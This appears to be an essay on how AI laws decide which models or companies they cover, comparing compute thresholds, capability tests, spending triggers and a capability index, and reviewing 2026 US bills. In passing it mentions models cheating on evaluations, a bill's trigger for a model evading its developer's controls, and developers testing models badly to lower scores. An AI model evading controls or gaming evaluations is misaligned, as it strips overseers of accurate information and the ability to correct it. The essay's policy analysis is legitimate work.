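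In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Lower measurements were uncertain too. For recent models, other reasonable ways of fitting the data lowered the time horizon at which a model succeeds 50% of the time by up to 35%, and doubled the horizon for 80% success. If a law had set a threshold at 20 hours, nobody could have shown whether Mythos Preview was above it.

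METR's earlier data showed the time horizon doubling about every four months. At that pace, it grows from 4 hours 49 minutes to 16 hours in about seven months. Tasks eight times as long would keep the test useful for only three more doublings, or one year. They would also be expensive, because an expert would need 128 hours, or more than three working weeks, to attempt just one.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's update, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that models did worse on work that called for judgement. METR's researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

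Open-ended tasks like these may take longer to saturate, but they are slower to grade. A computer can check whether a program works, while two experts may disagree about whether a proposed evaluation is useful, so a company could more easily dispute a result it didn't like.

Even running an existing test takes METR at least one to two weeks per model, partly because the software breaks and reviewers have to check for cheating. It skips some releases. As standard tests run out, evaluators also depend more on what the developer tells them. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, it relied mainly on one task, speeding up the training of a small language model, and on information Anthropic gave in a questionnaire and an interview. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but was not certain.

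### Thresholds that outlast their tests

A capability threshold goes out of date much more slowly than the test that measures it. A limit on lead in drinking water can stay the same for decades while laboratories replace their instruments several times. Similarly, Anthropic has kept much the same threshold for help with known biological weapons since Claude Opus 4, while its uplift trials have moved from general plans to full laboratory procedures.

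A law that names a particular benchmark and a passing score goes out of date whenever the benchmark saturates, and legislators then have to amend it. A law that describes the dangerous ability can leave the choice of test to evaluators. This gives evaluators a lot of power, since choosing an easier or harder test can change which models the law covers without any change to its wording.

Capability thresholds can still become outdated. Anthropic had to reword its threshold for new biological weapons because many models arguably met the old wording. A threshold can also end up covering nearly every model. For example, every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit at issue in the withdrawal of Fable 5, so a threshold at that level would no longer help a regulator choose which models to examine.

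This resembles the growing number of models above 10^25 operations, except that all the models above an outdated capability threshold have the ability it describes. If society has learned to cope with that ability, regulators have a reason to raise the threshold. Regulators can't tell from the number of operations alone whether the models above a compute threshold have anything dangerous in common.

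### Who can update the rules

A trigger that ages quickly is less of a problem if someone can update it quickly. The people with that power differ widely:

| Rule | Who can change it | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|
| EU threshold of 10^25 | European Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | No change since the Act took effect in 2024 |
| California threshold of 10^26 | The state legislature, after yearly advice from a department | No change; first advice due by January 2027 |
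| US classified cyber test | The NSA director, in consultation with other officials | First version due within 60 days; any later changes are secret |
| China's tests of data and answers | Companies update their questions monthly; the government sets the pass marks | Main pass marks the same in 2024 and 2025 |
| Anthropic's capability thresholds and tests | Anthropic | Policy rewritten in February 2026, with a threshold reworded by July |

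Legal power explains only part of the difference. The Commission was due to brief member states on an update in September 2025, but the number had not changed 15 months later. METR published longer tasks about six months after warning that its existing ones were too short. It had no governments to consult, and no company's legal duties depended directly on the result.

Slow changes do have some value, because a developer that reserves chips months ahead needs to know which rules will apply when training ends. It couldn't know this if the regulator moved its compute threshold every few months. New test questions are less disruptive if they measure the same ability, because the developer can still plan for the safeguards that ability requires.

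Companies update their triggers fastest, but they also gain the most from lenient updates. Anyone can see that the EU's compute threshold hasn't changed and argue about it. A company that replaces a saturated test with a new one may also be making its threshold easier to stay under, and outsiders can tell only if it runs both tests on the same models and publishes the results. METR did something similar when it enlarged its set of tasks in early 2026, keeping the old measurements on its website next to the new ones and publishing its raw data and analysis code.

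## Ways of combining the two

Compute thresholds give earlier notice and capability tests measure something closer to the danger, so a law might use both. Legislators then have to decide what happens to a model that meets one condition and not the other. They can avoid this question by regulating companies instead of models.

### Compute first, then tests

Heim and Koessler would use compute as a first filter. A developer whose model exceeds a compute threshold would notify the regulator and evaluate the model, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs. The filter is meant to show regulators which models could cause large-scale harm, and to make companies spend enough on understanding them.

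The best argument for this design is that it saves work. Imagine 1,000 new models, of which 20 are dangerous. A compute threshold catches 100 models, including 14 of the dangerous ones. Evaluators then test those 100. They recognise 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones:

dangerous models caught: 14 × 0.8 ≈ 11

harmless models flagged: 86 × 0.1 ≈ 9

Evaluators have tested a tenth of the models, and only nine harmless ones face serious duties. But nine dangerous models avoid those duties, three because evaluators misjudged them and six because the filter let them through. Tests can correct the filter when it catches a harmless model, but not when it lets a dangerous one through, because nobody tests the models it lets through. Better evaluations could therefore catch only the three that evaluators misjudged.

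If the tests came first, evaluators would see all 20 dangerous models, but they would have to examine 1,000 models and couldn't test any of them until it was built. Randomly checking models below the threshold wouldn't help much. Testing one in 20 of them would take 45 more evaluations, and each dangerous model among them would have only a 5% chance of being tested. A regulator would do better to pick models it has reason to suspect, such as one trained on viral genomes or distilled from a model that has failed a test.

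Heim and Koessler acknowledge that some dangerous models need little compute, and they expect separate rules for specialised AI to address part of the problem. Capable general-purpose models can also fall below the compute threshold. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Since they would count only pretraining compute, a model at a tenth of the threshold could perform like one above it.

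As compute becomes a worse guide to risk, they suggest adding other measures, such as capability evaluations to identify the most capable models and user numbers to identify the most widely used ones. But they think a first filter has to be easy to measure early on, which currently rules out both.

### Either test is enough

A law can also cover any model that meets either condition. In the same example, evaluators would test the 900 models below the threshold too, and find about five of the six dangerous ones. The law would then cover 19 of the 20 dangerous models instead of 11. It would also cover far more harmless ones, 86 because of their compute and 89 that the tests wrongly flag:

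86 + (894 × 0.1) ≈ 175

The EU's rules partly combine the two, since the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. Biden's executive order had a similar second route, a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. In both cases, each route can cover models that the other misses.

The main weakness is that someone has to test the 900 smaller models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that starting a developer's duties when its own tests find something dangerous would discourage it from investigating and disclosing its models' dangerous properties. This would be especially harmful because the public depends on the large developers for much of what it knows about the risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan would consider a trigger for models that clearly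 show a highly dangerous ability, but only with caution, because experts disagree about which abilities those are and what would count as evidence.

A regulator could avoid the incentive problem by requiring a short standard test of every model above a much lower compute threshold, such as 10^24 operations. The duty to test would then not depend on what the developer already knew. But this would again use compute as a filter, and models below the threshold would still be exempt.

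### Duties on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies at the frontier, whatever models they make. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration, and a legislature could count spending on compute instead.

One argument for a company-based law is that it is hard to say what counts as a model. Developers fine-tune existing models, combine them and connect them to other software, so a law that requires a report on each "new model" has to define when a changed model becomes new. Under a company-based law, a developer could instead report regularly on major new abilities in any system it is training, storing or using. It would also report any big decision likely to bring a large gain in ability, whether or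 not it called the result a new model.

Counting compute raises two similar problems that a spending trigger avoids. If a model keeps learning after release, all of its use might count as training. And if a model above the threshold discovers a much better design, which its developer then uses to train a model below the threshold, legislators would have to decide whether the second model has the same legal status as the first.

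Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A spy could steal a valuable training method, or an employee could sabotage a company's safety systems. A developer might own a very capable agent that knows no dangerous biology and a weaker model that does, and the two could be more dangerous together than alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, which American regulators supervise as firms because a mistake in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Regulators approve medicines one at a time, but a medicine rarely becomes more dangerous after leaving the factory.

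Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took no more than 10^26 operations to train strengthens the case for a spending trigger, which would cover the company and everything it builds, however efficient its training becomes.

A company might try to avoid regulation by splitting its research budget among several firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would rarely work, because banking and labour law already have ways to treat firms under common control as one, and because so few companies are at the frontier that regulators would notice.

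They take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities might spread to developers well behind the frontier. They admit they have no very good answer beyond large investments in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. In 2025 such spread was mostly a worry about the future. By November 2026 the House committees were reporting that anyone could strip the safeguards from a highly cyber-capable Chinese open model for a few thousand dollars. A $1 billion trigger would not cover someone who did this.

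A company trigger protects small developers, which is also a common reason for supporting compute thresholds. In a June 2026 disagreement between two AI researchers, Joshua Achiam criticised compute thresholds and Yo Shavit defended them as protection for small developers. Transformer had made a similar case in 2024, calling the thresholds the best available tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation.

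Shavit's point is sound for now. A run of 10^26 operations costs about $164 million at DeepSeek's rental price, so a small company can be sure that a threshold at that level doesn't apply to it. Under a capability test, it couldn't be sure before training. But the assurance from a compute threshold weakens as computing gets cheaper, and a spending trigger provides it more directly, because a company can check its spending in its own accounts.

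Legislators can also mix the two kinds of trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a law could apply to any developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 operations, but regulate the whole company's conduct. They see this as a reasonable step towards a trigger based on the company alone.

### A threshold that moves with the largest training runs

A law could set its compute threshold at a tenth of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that this threshold would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year, while a fixed one would cover more every year. Regulators could then plan their staffing, and legislators wouldn't have to keep updating the number.

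The practical problem is finding out how large the largest run was. If runs have grown fourfold a year since Gemini Ultra, the largest in late 2026 would be about 3.2 × 10^27 operations, and the threshold would be a tenth of that, 3.2 × 10^26. But outside estimates have often been too high. If no run has been larger than 3 × 10^26 operations, one outsider's guess for Claude Fable 5, the threshold would be 3 × 10^25, and Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, would still be above it.

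Developers could report their totals to the regulator in confidence. But other companies would need to know the threshold, and anyone could multiply it by ten to get the leader's total. The regulator could hide that total by rounding the threshold and updating it once a year, which would also give companies time to plan.

The more basic weakness is that the threshold rises for reasons unrelated to danger. If one company trains a model ten times larger than any before, its competitors' next models could fall outside the law while being just as useful to someone making a known biological weapon.

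### A threshold on a capability index

A capability index combines many tests into one score. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggest the Epoch Capabilities Index as one way for the government to track progress. The index builds on the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which estimates an ability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark so that they best explain the scores:

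expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

Here, s is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If s is 1, a model 2 points above the difficulty should score 88%, and one 5 points above should score over 99%. Two strong models may both score near 100% on an old benchmark, but a harder benchmark can still separate them on the same scale. An index can therefore stay useful after models max out its older tests, as long as someone keeps adding harder ones.

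An index threshold would cover a capable model however its developer made it, including by distillation or heavy reinforcement learning. It is therefore the most direct answer to the problem of better training methods.

But general ability is different from danger. A model could reach the threshold through mathematics and translation while being mediocre at hacking. A specialised biological model can't answer most of the questions, so it would have no meaningful score. Developers would also learn their result only after training, and could lower it by testing the model badly. Lifland and colleagues recommend including some private benchmarks to make the index harder to game. They would use the index to adjust companies' duties over time, not to decide which models a law covers.

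### Five models under the five designs

The table applies each design to five models. It assumes a fixed compute threshold of 10^25 operations, a spending threshold of $1 billion a year, and a moving threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. The index threshold is 140 on an index like Anthropic's, where GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5.

| Design | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | Evo 2 | 2026 Claude model under 10^26 | Claude Fable 5 (guessed at 3 × 10^26) | When the developer knows |
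|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, then tests | Tested | Missed | Missed | Tested if above 10^25 | Tested | Before training for the filter, after testing for the duties |
| Either compute or tests | Caught | Only if a test finds a danger | Only if a test finds a danger | Caught if above 10^25 or if a test finds a danger | Caught | Before training if above 10^25, otherwise after testing |
| Company spending | Caught | Unclear | Missed | Caught | Caught | When the company sets its budget |
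| Moving compute threshold | Caught in 2024, unclear now | Missed | Missed | Unclear | Caught or narrowly missed | Once the regulator publishes the threshold |
| Capability index | Probably missed | Probably missed | No meaningful score | Caught if near the frontier | Caught | After training |

Evo 2, the DNA model, falls outside almost all of these rules. Training it would have cost about $3.6 million at DeepSeek's rental price, so no spending threshold aimed at large AI companies would cover its developer. A law could cover it with a lower compute threshold for models trained on biological data or a test designed for biological models. Either could be an additional condition in a law where meeting any one condition is enough, but neither would have any effect if the law applied it only to models above an initial threshold that Evo 2 falls below.

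It is harder to tell whether a spending trigger would cover DeepSeek-V3. Its training run cost under $6 million, but the trigger would also count salaries, failed experiments and work on other models, and DeepSeek doesn't publish those totals.

The results for Claude depend heavily on where legislators set the threshold. With a filter at 10^26 instead of 10^25, the compute-then-tests design would miss Llama and the smaller Claude model, even if that Claude model were among the best in the world. The spending trigger is the only design that would be certain to cover the smaller Claude model, and Anthropic would know before training that it was covered.

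A law can reasonably leave out some models. Llama 3.1 405B was among the best open models in 2024 but is now ordinary, so a law meant for frontier models should probably no longer cover it. A law about AI help with biological weapons should exclude it only if tests show that it can't provide any.

### The bills and proposals of 2026

Anthropic has called since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. In October Politico obtained a draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would periodically examine developers and their frontier models, and would have to report any imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk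 of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The bill would thus use compute to select models for examination and evidence of danger to determine which ones the government could block.

Critics objected to both halves. The investor David Sacks, who served as President Trump's AI adviser, objected to the trigger, warning that a bill with a threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His objection is reasonable if the threshold is the only condition, since a run of that size already costs about $16 million at DeepSeek's rental price. A separate condition on company size would largely address it,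 if legislators set that condition high enough.

Safety advocates thought the draft gave the government too little power. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that it would arguably make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. Anthropic then said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would not have satisfied these critics, because they objected to what happens once a model is covered.

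The FRONTIER Act combines compute, company size and evidence of danger. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the original version in July. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a June draft, the Great American AI Act, had already added a revenue threshold to the definition of a frontier developer. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers in the July bill, each with all the duties of the tier below:

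| Tier | Who is in it | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish transparency reports and report serious incidents |
| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a risk framework, with a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion in that time | Hire a licensed outside organisation for continuing assessment |

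A company that raised $5 billion and spent it all on research would stay in the lowest tier if it sold almost nothing, so the revenue condition weakens the spending condition.

The Commerce Secretary could also suspend or restrict a frontier model after finding that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. This power depends on what a model might do, but it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under the July wording, it would not have reached most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, however dangerous one of them turned out to be. The compute threshold would limit this emergency power even though officials would use it only once they had direct evidence of danger, and so would not need compute as a proxy.

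The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a Commerce official raise the thresholds but not lower them. The official would have to consider improvements in algorithms, even though these are a reason to lower a compute threshold. The thresholds would be reviewed at least every two years, and a change would take at least 180 days to come into effect. If the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year, they would grow 16-fold between reviews two years apart, so the threshold wouldn't track them closely either.

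Trahan released a revised version in November, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two rival bills: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own duties in the areas it covered.

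Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models against official standards before anyone used them, even internally. Testing before internal use would address a gap in Trump's June order, which provides for review only before release.

The sponsors of a bipartisan AI safety bill published an outline on 19 November and draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes the bill as built to adapt as the technology changes, but doesn't explain which models would count as "frontier".

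That definition matters more because most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months. If algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year, developers would by then need about a fifteenth of the compute for the same ability:

6^1.5 ≈ 14.7

A compute threshold set for today's models would be badly out of date when the duties began, unless the regulator could lower it first.

The SAFE AI Act would also let federal officials limit how fast a company's models improve, or how much goes into developing them. Lifland and colleagues had set out several ways to do this in August, after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development. Lifland and colleagues would start with a temporary pause if dangerous abilities were close. One longer-term option would require companies to spend,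 for example, at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety work whose code and results they publish. This would limit how companies develop AI, but the government would test what the models can do and adjust the percentages if progress was too fast.

Another option would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. An auditor could check the date without measuring the model's ability, but would still have to establish which model did the research. The group's preferred long-term system would regulate risk itself, with outside assessors estimating how much each company creates. Its example is a limit of 1% existential risk per month, which is less strict than it sounds. A company that stayed at the limit for a year would run a total risk of:

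1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 11%

Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates are subjective, which makes the system more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government than a rule about how companies divide their compute would be.
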